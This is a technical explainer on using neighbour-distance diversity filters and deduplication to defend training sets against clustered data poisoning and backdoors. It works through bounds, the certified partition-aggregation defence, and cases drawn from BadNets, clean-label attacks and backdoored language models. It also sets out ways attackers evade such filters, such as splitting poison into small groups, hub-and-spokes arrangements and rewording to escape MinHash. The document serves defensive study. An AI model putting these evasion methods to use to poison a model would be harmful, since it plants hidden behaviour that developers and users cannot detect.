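# Choosing diverse training samples by neighbour distance as a defence against clustered data poisoning

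## Backdoors, near-duplicates and neighbour distance

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants or alters some of a machine-learning model's training samples (images, sentences, recordings, network traffic). The developers train on the whole collection without noticing, and the model learns something the attacker chose. Nobody can check a modern training set by hand, as Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) point out in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, so defenders look for automatic rules that decide which samples to keep. One such rule, a diversity filter, measures how far each sample lies from its neighbours and favours isolated samples over clustered ones.

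On 12 November 2026 Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an account of attacks on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software for a developer. It discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can trigger remote code execution, meaning that an outsider's commands run on the victim's machine. A poisoned agent with access to a computer can therefore do much more damage than a poisoned image classifier, which gives wrong labels.

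### How an attacker plants a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned samples and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern, a word or a sound.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, with 50,000 training images in ten classes, including birds, frogs and trucks. To plant a backdoor, an attacker could pick a few of these images at random, paste a black-and-white pattern of three by three pixels into a corner of each, and change their labels to "bird". The model could memorise each mislabelled image separately, but because they all carry the same patch, it can fit them all by learning a single association between the patch and "bird". Afterwards the attacker can add the patch to a new photograph of a truck and the model will label it a bird. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reproduced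 this attack and found that 75 poisoned images were enough.

The method goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which also tested it on road signs. They put a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, on stop signs in the training photographs and relabelled those signs as speed limits. The trained detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. The attacker in *BadNets* runs the training as well as supplying the data, whereas the attacker in Turner and colleagues' experiments only puts samples into the dataset, which a data filter might be able to stop.

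Three measurements describe how such an attack went.

- **Poisoning rate** is the share of the training set that is poisoned: N_p / N, for N_p poisoned samples among N. The 75 images above make a rate of 0.15%. The denominator needs watching, because Turner and colleagues often give the share of a single class, and 6% of one CIFAR-10 class is only 0.6% of the whole set.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier f, a function T that adds the trigger and a target label t, it is the probability that f(T(x)) = t for a test input x whose true label is not t. Real birds stay out of the count, since the model ought to call them birds anyway.
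- **Clean accuracy** is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger. Some papers call it natural accuracy.

Developers normally check clean accuracy before they release a model, but a backdoor barely changes it. The road-sign detector with the yellow-square backdoor averaged 89.3% on ordinary images, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor. Defenders can also use clean accuracy to measure the harm done by filtering, because a rule that discards too many useful samples will lower it.

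An attacker who poisons a language model usually wants a certain kind of output instead of a label. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoored model as having learned a conditional instruction to carry out the attacker's chosen activity if the trigger phrase appears. The poison can enter as early as pretraining, when a language model first learns from a large body of text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu, Loughridge and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that reach an agent this way, including an attack aimed at remote code execution.

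### Dirty-label and clean-label attacks

The patched frog labelled "bird" is an example of a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker changes labels as well as inputs. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only samples that already belong to the target class and leaves every label correct.

Changing labels makes poisoned samples easier to detect. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set of 50,000 that contained 100 poisoned samples with wrong labels. About 20 of these were among the 300 images that fitted their labels worst, and anyone looking at them could see that the labels were wrong. This check doesn't expose clean-label poisons, because their labels match what the images show.

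Clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate than attacks that change labels, and still succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Turner and colleagues first tried putting the patch on real bird images and keeping the bird label, which hardly worked. Even with a quarter of a class patched, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A model can recognise a bird by its shape, so it has little need to rely on the patch. They then made the images harder for a model to recognise before adding the patch, either by changing the pixels slightly in a way computed to mislead a classifier or by using an image-generating model to blend the picture towards a different class. People still saw a bird. With the pixel changes, 75 poisoned images per attack gave more than 50% success on half the classes.

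A clean-label attacker has to plant more samples than one who can change labels, and has to take them all from one class. Both constraints should make the poisoned samples more crowded, which is mildly encouraging for a filter that works by distance. But the clean samples in that class are in the same neighbourhood and may be just as crowded.

### Why repetition gives influence

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to make a total error small. Gu and colleagues write that total as a sum over the training set:

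L(θ) = ℓ(x₁, y₁; θ) + ℓ(x₂, y₂; θ) + … + ℓ(x_N, y_N; θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, and each term ℓ is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on one input x with label y. Training changes the parameters in small steps. At each step, every sample in use contributes the negative gradient of its loss, which is the direction that would lower that loss fastest. The step follows the sum of these contributions.

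If a sample appears m times, its loss enters the sum m times, so training pushes the model towards fitting it about m times as strongly as a sample that appears once. Turner and colleagues divide the sum by N to get an average, but the ratio stays the same because the copies together hold m/N of the weight and the single sample holds 1/N.

Near-duplicates are samples that differ but lie within a small chosen distance of one another. They act almost like copies, provided that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the pull. Their pulls then add up in a way that those of unrelated samples do not. The sum of 75 pulls of length 1 has length 75 if they all point in the same direction, but only √75, or about 8.7, if they are all at right angles to each other.

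Patched photographs of frogs and trucks fall somewhere between. Each pull can be split into a part s that all the poisoned samples share, which ties the patch to "bird", and a remainder rᵢ that depends on the particular picture. Over m samples the total is

m·s + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m)

and if the remainders are unrelated, the bracket grows only about as fast as √m while the shared part grows as m. This is an idealised account, but it helps to explain why poisoned samples can reinforce one another without looking alike. An attacker needs repetition of the trigger and its target. Repeating the entire sample is merely the crudest way to get it.

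The factor m also holds only at a given moment in training, between samples that the model fits equally well. Turner and colleagues note that the usual losses give more weight to samples the model fits badly. With cross-entropy, the most common loss for classifiers, the gradient with respect to the given label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label. Seventy-five copies at p = 0.99 contribute a total of 0.75, which is less than the 0.9 from one unfamiliar sample at p = 0.1. So the model learns a repeated pattern quickly, and the copies then have much less influence on training. Zhao and Wressnegger do find that models become confident about poisoned samples early on.

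### Embeddings and distance

A filter needs a numerical measure of how similar two samples are. Comparing raw inputs is often misleading. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of its pixel values, but a person sees the same picture. Many filters therefore compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sample, and similar samples have embeddings that lie close together. Embeddings commonly come from the inner layers of a neural network, which may be the model under attack or one trained earlier on other data (a pretrained model).

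Two distances between embeddings u and v are in common use. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

√((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (u_d − v_d)²)

Cosine distance compares only the directions of two embeddings, u and v. It equals 1 − (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where u·v is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 0 when the embeddings point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. If a developer first scales all embeddings to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both rank neighbours identically. Without this scaling, the rankings can differ.

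Neighbour distance turns these pairwise figures into one score per sample. The score can be the distance to the nearest neighbour, the distance to the k-th nearest, or the average distance over the k nearest. The table shows all three for four samples with two-dimensional embeddings, using Euclidean distance and k = 2.

| Sample | Embedding | Distances to the others | Nearest | 2nd nearest | Average of 2 nearest |
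|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | B 1, C 4, D 10 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| B | (4, 2) | A 1, C 3, D 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | (4, 5) | B 3, A 4, D 6 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| D | (4, 11) | C 6, B 9, A 10 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |

D is the most isolated sample by every form, so a diversity filter would favour it. With a threshold of 1.5, the nearest-neighbour form marks A and B as crowded, while the other two forms mark nothing, because A and B each have only one close neighbour. In general, a sample's k-th nearest neighbour can be close only if the sample has at least k close neighbours, so the k-th-neighbour form misses groups of k or fewer members unless clean samples happen to lie nearby. A large k gives a steadier measurement but lets small groups through.

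C's nearest neighbour also depends on the distance measure. It is B by Euclidean distance but D by cosine distance (0.05, against 0.09 for B), because C points in a direction more similar to D's than to B's.

### What the defence takes for granted

A diversity filter is meant to remove redundant samples, so that developers do not spend computing time on many that teach a model the same thing. It is also meant to limit the influence of clusters, and so of any attacker who relies on repetition. If all 75 poisoned CIFAR-10 images lay in one cluster, all closer together than the filter's threshold, and the filter kept one of them and dropped nothing else, the poisoning rate would fall from 0.15% to 0.002%.

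Choosing samples by neighbour distance can remove redundancy whenever the data contain repeats, but it protects against poisoning only if the poisoned samples lie close together, as they do in some attacks. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) studies an attack that has no trigger and lowers a model's overall accuracy. The attack builds each poisoned sample as a weighted sum of real samples from one class, then adjusts the weights to move the result to where that class is densest. The poisoned samples end up clustered near the class average. One of the paper's defences flags a sample if its average distance to its nearest neighbours is low. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this defence caught every poisoned sample and flagged no clean ones.

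That perfect score is little evidence of how the defence would perform against backdoors. Gulciftci and Gursoy designed it after observing how this particular attack's samples cluster, and that clustering results from how the attack is built. Their default setting also counts a tenth of the dataset as each sample's neighbours. In a training set of 50,000, a poisoned image would have 5,000 neighbours. If it belonged to a group of 75 poisoned images, at most 74 of those neighbours could come from the group, so its average neighbour distance would mostly reflect clean data.

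Some backdoor defences rest on a related but weaker assumption. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups by the trained model's final-layer activations and flags the smaller group. The method assumes, in the words of *SAGE* (2026), that poisoned samples "form a distinct cluster within their label". That cluster need not be tight, because poisoned samples can be far from the clean ones and also widely spaced among themselves. A diversity filter would then favour them over clean data.

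How close two samples are also depends on the representation used to measure distance. A patched frog and a patched truck share nine pixels out of 1,024, so they are far apart as raw images. A pretrained model that was not trained on the patch will probably place one among frogs and the other among trucks. The two may be closer together in the poisoned model's features. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their road-sign detectors that became active only when the trigger was present, and such features would bring triggered images together regardless of their other content. For language models, distance can also be measured between responses, since an attacker can attach nearly the same response to a thousand unrelated prompts.

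## How a distance filter treats a tight cluster of poisoned samples

Suppose an attacker plants m poisoned samples with nearly identical embeddings. How many of them reach the model depends on the filtering rule, and three are common. A greedy threshold considers samples one at a time and rejects any that are too close to one already accepted. A k-th-neighbour filter scores each sample by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and drops the samples with the lowest scores. Farthest-first selection builds a coreset, a subset that represents the full dataset, by repeatedly adding the sample farthest from those already chosen.

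The rules give different results on the four samples A, B, C and D in the table above. Greedy selection with a threshold of 1.5, applied in alphabetical order, keeps A, C and D, whereas the same cut-off on nearest-neighbour distance removes both A and B. Farthest-first selection starting from A adds D, then C, then B.

### The greedy threshold

The developer sets a distance δ and puts the samples in some order. The filter accepts the first sample, then accepts each later one only if it is at least δ from every sample already accepted.

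If a cluster of m poisoned samples has a diameter (the largest distance between any two members) below δ, the filter accepts at most one of them, because it can't accept two samples closer than δ. This holds for any m and any processing order. The filter accepts none if it has already accepted a clean sample within δ of them all.

The same rule can also remove clean samples. If a poisoned sample comes early in the order, the filter accepts it and then rejects every clean sample within δ of it. An attacker who can influence the order, for instance through file names or upload dates, can use this to exclude clean samples.

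Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish two ways of removing duplicates. "Delete all but one" keeps one copy, as the greedy threshold does within a tight cluster, while "delete all" removes every sample that has a duplicate. They note that developers have used both and that most large language models and image generators train on deduplicated data.

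In the worst case, the filter compares every pair of samples, so N samples require N(N − 1)/2 distances. For 10,200 samples, that is about 52 million distances. With 512-dimensional embeddings, this takes roughly 27 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes. The filter often computes fewer distances because it can stop comparing a sample once it finds an accepted neighbour closer than δ. A billion samples would make 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, which is why semantic deduplication of web-scale datasets compares samples only within preselected groups.

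### When the cluster is wider than the threshold

An attacker may not manage, or want, to keep all the poisoned samples within δ of each other. Suppose instead that they lie in a ball of radius R, in an embedding space of d dimensions. The number that a greedy threshold can accept is then at most

(1 + 2R/δ)^d

Currier, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Improved bounds for lines and 1-separated sets in Euclidean Ramsey theory*, prove the bound above by comparing volumes, as a step in a problem about colouring the points of space. Balls of radius δ/2 around the accepted samples do not overlap, because their centres are at least δ apart, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + δ/2. The number of accepted samples is therefore at most the volume of the large ball divided by that of a small one. Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so this ratio is ((R + δ/2)/(δ/2))^d.

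With R = δ, the bound is 3^d:

| Dimensions | Largest number the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 |
| 5 | 243 |
| 10 | 59,049 |
| 512 | about 2 × 10²⁴⁴ |

This is a fair estimate in two dimensions, where the true maximum is 7 (the centre and the corners of a hexagon). But by five dimensions the bound no longer limits an attacker with 200 samples, and embeddings commonly have hundreds of dimensions. A tighter bound helps very little. For R = 5δ, Currier and colleagues lower the base of the power from 11 to about 6.8 when d is large, but the bound still grows exponentially with d.

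The bound is loose, but a small ball can still hold many poisoned samples that pass the filter. Moving a distance of δ/√2 (about 0.71δ) from a centre point in both directions along every axis gives 2d points, no two of which are closer than δ. In 512 dimensions, a ball of that radius can therefore hold 1,024 samples, and a greedy threshold accepts all of them.

For smaller balls there is a useful bound that does not involve the dimension. Take n accepted samples in a ball of radius R. The squared distances over all pairs add up to at most n²R², and each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs contributes at least δ². Rearranging gives

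n ≤ 1 / (1 − 2R²/δ²), provided that R < δ/√2.

At most 3 samples can survive the filter when the cluster's radius R is 0.6δ, and at most 50 when it is 0.7δ. In a high-dimensional space, increasing the radius from 0.5δ to 0.71δ takes the filter from removing nearly the whole cluster to possibly removing none of it. A developer who sets δ slightly too low could therefore lose the protection altogether.

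Debenedetti and colleagues built an arrangement of this kind, called "hub-and-spokes". They start from one sample, the hub, and construct up to d − 1 spokes whose embeddings all have cosine similarity (1 minus cosine distance) α to the hub, where α is the level at which the filter treats two samples as duplicates. The spokes share only the hub's direction with each other, so the similarity between any two is α², which is lower than α (about 0.90 when α = 0.95). They then computed images whose embeddings follow this pattern. If the filter processes the hub first, it rejects every spoke. An attacker can get the spokes past the filter by leaving the hub out.

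### The k-th-neighbour filter

Here the developer drops all samples that score below a cut-off, and the decisions don't depend on any order.

If a cluster has m > k samples, each sample has at least k others within the cluster's diameter ε, so none scores above ε. Any cut-off above ε then removes the whole cluster, including the one sample that a greedy threshold could keep.

If a cluster contains m near-copies and m is at most k, each member's k-th nearest neighbour lies outside the cluster. If the cluster is at distance D from all other samples, every member scores at least D. The filter therefore treats the near-copies as m separate outliers and keeps them all.

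An attacker who knows k can easily evade this filter. With k = 10, the attacker can divide 200 poisoned samples into twenty tight groups of ten and place the groups far from each other and from the clean data. All 200 survive, whereas a greedy threshold would leave 20 of them, one from each group.

Lowering k lets the filter catch smaller clusters of poisoned samples, but it also removes more clean data. With k = 1, the filter drops both samples in any near-identical pair, whether poisoned or clean. It would drop two photographs of the same rare object taken a second apart, and the training set might then contain no images of that object.

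The way the developer sets the cut-off also matters. Many would rather fix the number of samples to drop than a distance. Whether the filter removes a poisoned cluster then depends on how much repetition the clean data contain. If the developer drops 4,000 samples and 4,000 clean ones have closer neighbours than the poisoned ones do, every poisoned sample stays. If the filter removes samples one at a time and recomputes the scores after each removal, it can leave part of the cluster behind. Once the cluster is down to k members, each has only k − 1 close neighbours left, so their scores jump and the filter stops removing them.

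An exact k-th-neighbour filter has to compute all N(N − 1)/2 distances, because it can't stop at the first close neighbour, but it only has to store the k smallest distances for each sample. Approximate search methods compute fewer distances, but they sometimes miss a neighbour, which makes a crowded sample seem more isolated than it is.

### Farthest-first selection

*Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) addresses how to choose images for people to label when labelling all of them would cost too much. It uses coverage-based selection, which aims to pick b samples so that every sample in the dataset lies near a chosen one. The covering radius is the largest distance from any sample to its nearest chosen one, and the k-center problem is to find the b samples that minimise it.

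The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case exactly and efficiently, so Sener and Savarese used a greedy method called k-center greedy. It starts from one or more chosen samples and repeatedly adds the sample whose nearest chosen sample is farthest away.

The resulting covering radius is at most twice the best possible. To see why, suppose the method has chosen b samples and some remaining sample is at least r from all of them. Then these b + 1 samples are all at least r apart. For any other choice of b centres, two of these samples must share a nearest centre, which is at least r/2 from one of them.

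Suppose a tight cluster of poisoned samples has diameter ε and lies at distance D from all other data. Until this method chooses a member of the cluster, the whole cluster is at least D from every chosen sample, so the method must choose one before the covering radius can fall below D. Every other member is then within ε of a chosen sample, and the method will not choose a second one until every sample in the dataset is that close to a chosen one. If D is 5 and ε is 0.1, the coreset holds exactly one poisoned sample while the covering radius shrinks from 5 to 0.1. That range normally covers any coreset size a developer would want.

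If the developer stops farthest-first selection as soon as the covering radius falls below δ, all chosen samples are at least δ apart and every other sample is within δ of a chosen one. A greedy threshold would choose the same set if it received the samples in farthest-first order, so the same cluster bounds apply.

Farthest-first selection can pick poisoned samples early if they are widely scattered rather than tightly clustered. Suppose each of 200 poisoned samples is farther from every other sample than any clean sample is from its neighbours. The selection takes all 200 before it fills in the finer detail of the clean data. They could then make up 20% of a coreset of 1,000 samples, although they were only 2% of the original 10,200. Zhao and Wressnegger likewise warn that full coverage makes a coreset more likely to include poisoned samples.

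Sener and Savarese acknowledged their method's weakness to outliers and proposed a variant that may leave a limited number of samples uncovered, which they set at one in 10,000. In a set of 10,200, that is a single sample, so the method would still have to cover a remote group of 200. A limit of 200 would let it ignore the whole group, but would also let it ignore 200 rare clean samples instead.

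They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a model can do worse on the whole dataset than on the chosen subset by at most a constant times the covering radius, plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. A new label therefore lowers the bound only if it reduces the covering radius, which a second copy from a tight cluster rarely does. But the proof assumes that all samples are independent draws from one distribution and that the probability of each label changes smoothly from one input to the next. An attacker who plants patched frogs labelled "bird" beside ordinary frogs can break both assumptions.

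Farthest-first selection takes fairly little compute. The method stores each sample's distance to its nearest chosen sample and, after each pick, measures every sample's distance to the new pick only. Making b picks from N samples therefore requires about b × N distance calculations. In Sener and Savarese's runs on 50,000 images, with 10,000 already chosen and 5,000 to add, computing a table of distances took 104.2 seconds, and the greedy step then took 2 seconds.

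The three rules compare as follows for m poisoned samples far from the clean data.

| Rule | One tight cluster | All far apart | Distances to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy threshold | At most 1 survives | All m survive | Up to N(N − 1)/2 |
| k-th-neighbour filter | None survives if m > k; all survive if m ≤ k | All m survive | N(N − 1)/2 |
| Farthest-first selection | 1 enters early, the others very late | All m enter early | About b × N |

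### Count and share after filtering

A distance filter also removes clean samples, so the share of poison in the training set can rise even when the filter works as designed. For example, a training set with 10,000 clean samples and 200 poisoned ones has a poisoning rate of 200/10,200, or 1.96%. Suppose a greedy threshold keeps 6,000 of the clean samples and, for simplicity, that the poisoned samples are too far from the clean ones to affect which 6,000 it keeps.

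| How the 200 poisoned samples lie | Surviving poison | New poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tight cluster | 1 | 0.017% |
| Twenty tight groups of ten | 20 | 0.33% |
| A hundred tight pairs | 100 | 1.64% |
| All farther apart than δ | 200 | 3.23% |

In the best case, the filter cuts the poisoning rate by a factor of more than 100, but in the worst case it raises the rate by almost two thirds. The rate stays the same if 120 poisoned samples survive, because the filter then keeps 60% of both the poisoned and the clean samples. In general, filtering multiplies the ratio of poisoned to clean samples by p/c, where p is the fraction of poisoned samples that the filter keeps and c is the fraction of clean samples that it keeps.

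Discarding 40% of the data at random would leave about 120 poisoned samples and an unchanged poisoning rate of 1.96%. When the poisoned samples are widely spread, a diversity filter does worse than random removal because it raises the proportion of poisoned samples in the training set.

A distance filter greatly reduces both the number of poisoned samples in a tight cluster and their share of the training set. If 200 poisoned samples are widely spread instead, the filter can keep them all while removing clean samples, which raises the poisoned share. This strengthens the attack if its success depends on that share, but leaves it as dangerous as before if success depends on the number of poisoned samples.

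There are arguments both for the number of poisoned samples and for their share of the training set as the measure of an attack's strength. A rare trigger, such as an unusual patch, appears in no clean sample, so clean samples do little to weaken the association between the patch and its target. Removing 4,000 of them leaves the poisoned samples' effect on the model much the same, which suggests that the number matters. When the trigger also occurs in ordinary data, as a common word does, clean samples weaken the association, so removing them should help the attacker even if the number of poisoned samples stays the same.

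The effect of the poisoning rate also depends on the training schedule. Training for a fixed number of passes through the data uses each surviving poisoned sample equally often, whatever the size of the set. But some developers fix the number of training steps, each on a small random batch, so a higher poisoning rate exposes the model to the trigger more often. With batches of 128, an average batch contains 2.5 poisoned samples at a rate of 1.96% and 4.1 at 3.23%.

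*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to care about the share of poisoned samples in a training set. It proposes that if a learner needs n clean samples to predict accurately, a training set of N samples can tolerate a number of poisoned samples roughly proportional to N/n. The tolerable share is then about 1/n, whatever N is. A filter lowers N, which reduces the number of poisoned samples the set can tolerate. But if the filter drops only redundant samples, a model may also need fewer of the remaining ones, so n would fall too and the tolerable number might hardly change. The conjecture concerns the worst possible attack, so it doesn't predict how many poisoned samples a particular backdoor needs. That takes an experiment, such as the one in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*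 (2026), which measures attack success with between 1 and 8,192 poisoned samples left after filtering.

### One inserted sample can reverse every later decision

A greedy distance threshold keeps at most one sample from a tight cluster, whatever the processing order, but small changes to the data can greatly change which other samples it keeps. Suppose samples lie along a line at 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.7, 3.6 and so on, and the filter processes them from left to right with δ = 1. It accepts 0, rejects 0.9 because it is too close to 0, accepts 1.8, and goes on accepting every second sample. If an attacker inserts one sample at −0.5, at the front of the order, the filter accepts it, rejects 0, accepts 0.9, rejects 1.8, and so on, reversing its decision on every original sample.

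| Sample | Original decision | Decision after the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (absent) | Accept |
| 0 | Accept | Reject, 0.5 from −0.5 |
| 0.9 | Reject | Accept |
| 1.8 | Accept | Reject, 0.9 from 0.9 |
| 2.7 | Reject | Accept |
| 3.6 | Accept | Reject, 0.9 from 2.7 |

Every later decision flips, however long the line is. With 1,000 clean samples, one insertion makes the filter swap the 500 it used to keep for the 500 it used to discard. If the new sample had come last, the filter would have rejected it for being too close to 0, and nothing else would have changed.

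A cleverer deterministic rule would not solve this. If we link every two samples closer than δ, the samples that a greedy threshold accepts form a maximal independent set, which means that no two accepted samples are linked and every rejected sample is linked to an accepted one. In *Optimal Dynamic Distributed MIS*, Censor-Hillel, Haramaty and Karnin (2015) studied how to maintain such a set in a computer network as links and machines are added and removed. They proved that for any deterministic method, some single change forces all n machines to switch between accepted and rejected.

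Their example has two groups of equal size. Every member of one group is linked to every member of the other, and no two members of the same group are linked. (For groups of two, each group can be a pair of opposite corners of a square whose sides are shorter than δ and whose diagonals are longer.) The only maximal independent sets are the two complete groups. Suppose a method picks the first group, and someone then deletes its members one by one. Once they are all gone, the method can only pick the second group, so at some point a single deletion must have made it switch groups.

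Random order is much better on average. Censor-Hillel and colleagues showed that if the greedy method processes the members in a uniformly random order, the expected number that switch after any one change is at most 1, so 200 insertions alter at most 200 decisions on average. This requires that the attacker not know the order when choosing the insertions, so a developer should shuffle the data after collecting it and keep the shuffle secret. Even then, a single change can occasionally cause many switches. For any number t, there are cases in which one change has at least a 1-in-t chance of causing a number of switches proportional to t.

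The other two rules have similar weaknesses. In farthest-first selection, each pick depends on all the earlier ones, so changing an early pick can alter many later ones. In a k-th-neighbour filter with k = 1, adding a sample at the hub of a hub-and-spokes arrangement gives every spoke a close neighbour, so the filter drops all the spokes.

The same difficulty arises in differential privacy, a formal guarantee that adding, removing or changing one person's data barely alters the result of a computation. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, point out that deduplication undermines this guarantee, because whether a sample stays depends on which other samples are nearby. They define the sensitivity of a pre-processing step as the largest number of samples it can treat differently when one entry in the dataset changes. For a greedy threshold on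 the line above, the sensitivity equals the size of the dataset.

An attacker can exploit this dependence. In one of their privacy attacks, Debenedetti and colleagues plant mislabelled spokes around a target image. The filter tends to remove spokes if the target is in the dataset and keeps them all if it is not. The attacker then queries the trained model to check whether it learned the wrong label, and can infer from this whether the target was in the dataset.

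A developer can make the filter more stable by having each decision depend on fewer other samples. For example, they could divide the space of a fixed, pretrained embedding into small cubes and keep the first sample in each cube by some fixed sorting order. Inserting one sample could then affect only its own cube. But in a d-dimensional embedding, a tight cluster located where cubes meet can fall into as many as 2^d of them, and one member could survive from each, so the filter would no longer limit each cluster to one survivor.

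### Partition aggregation and what a certificate needs

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given prediction. The proof in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) relies on a vote. The developer divides the training set into separate groups, trains one classifier on each group, and has all of them vote on every test input. A hash function, a fixed rule for turning a sample into a number, assigns each sample to its group. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of groups.

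The proof works because a sample's group depends on that sample alone. Inserting or removing one image changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a photograph, and 30 choose "truck", 12 "bird" and 8 other classes. Eight changes to the training set could move at most eight votes from truck to bird, leaving truck ahead by 22 to 20. A ninth could make it 21 each, and ties go to the class with the lower number, which in CIFAR-10 is bird. So the prediction is safe against any eight insertions or removals.

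*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoor attacks, in which test inputs carry a trigger, provided that the trigger would not fool the classifiers if they had been trained on clean data. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the poisoned samples are arranged in any embedding.

This generality comes with lower accuracy. With 50 groups on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could certify half of the test images against nine insertions or removals, and clean accuracy was 70.16%. An ordinary network of a more recent design reached 94.64% in Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments on clean data. With 250 groups, each classifier had only about 200 images to learn from. Clean accuracy fell to 55.65%, and half of the test images could be certified against only five changes. Results were much better on MNIST, an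 easier dataset, where 1,200 groups gave 95.85% clean accuracy and certified half of the test images against 448 changes.

Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so a certificate for nine changes covers only four altered images, fewer than the 75 used in Turner and colleagues' backdoor. Still, doing much better may be hard in general. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* shows that, if the lethal dose conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient classifiers is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* refines the method by making the groups larger and letting them overlap in a controlled way.

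The cluster bound for a greedy threshold gives no guarantee comparable to partition aggregation's. It limits how many samples from a tight cluster survive, but an attacker can avoid that limit by spreading the samples out. Even when the cluster is tight and only one sample survives, the bound doesn't limit that sample's effect on the trained model, whereas partition aggregation confines each sample's effect to a single vote. As the line of samples at 0, 0.9, 1.8 and so on shows, a poisoned sample can also change which clean samples the model trains on, and the bound doesn't count those changes.

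Running a greedy threshold before partition aggregation can remove the certificate's guarantee for the original data. With 1,000 clean samples on a line, one insertion can change the filtered set by 1,001 samples, because 500 clean samples leave, the other 500 enter, and the inserted sample is added. A certificate that covers nine changes to the filtered set then doesn't cover even one insertion into the original data.

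The developer can avoid this by dividing the data into groups first and then filtering within each group. Levine and Feizi's theorem holds for any fixed, deterministic way of producing a classifier from a group, and filtering followed by training qualifies if the developer fixes the order of the samples and the random seed. An inserted sample may change every filtering decision in its own group, but it still changes at most one vote.

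The filter then adds little to the guarantee. Exact copies of a poisoned image all go to the same group because they have the same pixel sum, but near-duplicates may not. If two images differ by one brightness step in a single pixel, their sums differ by 1, so they go to different groups. An attacker with 200 near-identical images can use such changes to reach all 50 groups, and the filter in each group may keep one. All 50 votes must count as lost under the theorem, even though one poisoned image among about a thousand clean ones might not change any of them.

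## Removing near-duplicates from large datasets: savings, lost accuracy and copied poison

Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated samples, is the most widely used diversity filter. Developers run it on web text, images and video, mainly to save computing time and to stop models from reproducing their training data. Any protection against poisoning is a by-product, and it depends on whether the attacker's samples are similar to each other by the measure the software uses, which may be exact content, shared phrases or embeddings.

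### Repeated text and what models do with it

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four English text datasets for repetition. One was C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. Its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but it still contained one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times.

They used two methods. The first looks for any run of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that occurs in more than one document and deletes the repeat. The second compares whole documents by the five-token phrases they contain. If A and B are the sets of phrases in two documents, their overlap s is the number of phrases in both sets divided by the number in either. Computing this for every pair would take far too long, so a technique called MinHash gives each document a short signature and compares only documents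 whose signatures partly match. With Lee and colleagues' settings, a pair with overlap s becomes a candidate with probability

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that a pair of documents is flagged as a candidate is 99.5% for an overlap of 0.8, but 30% for 0.7 and only 1.6% for 0.6. A second check then confirms the pair if few enough edits would turn one document into the other. An attacker who rewords each poisoned document until any two share about half their phrases would almost always escape detection.

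The phrase method marked 3% of C4 and almost 14% of RealNews, a dataset of news articles, as near-duplicates. One group of near-duplicates in C4 had 250,933 members. Lee and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and deduplicated versions of C4. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the tokens the model generated without a prompt were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training set. Deduplication cut this to between 0.1% and 0.2%, and the models predicted new text about as well or better.

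*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) compares how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data with how often models of up to 1.5 billion parameters reproduced it. The models generated a sequence with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one, although ten copies have only roughly ten times the influence of one during training.

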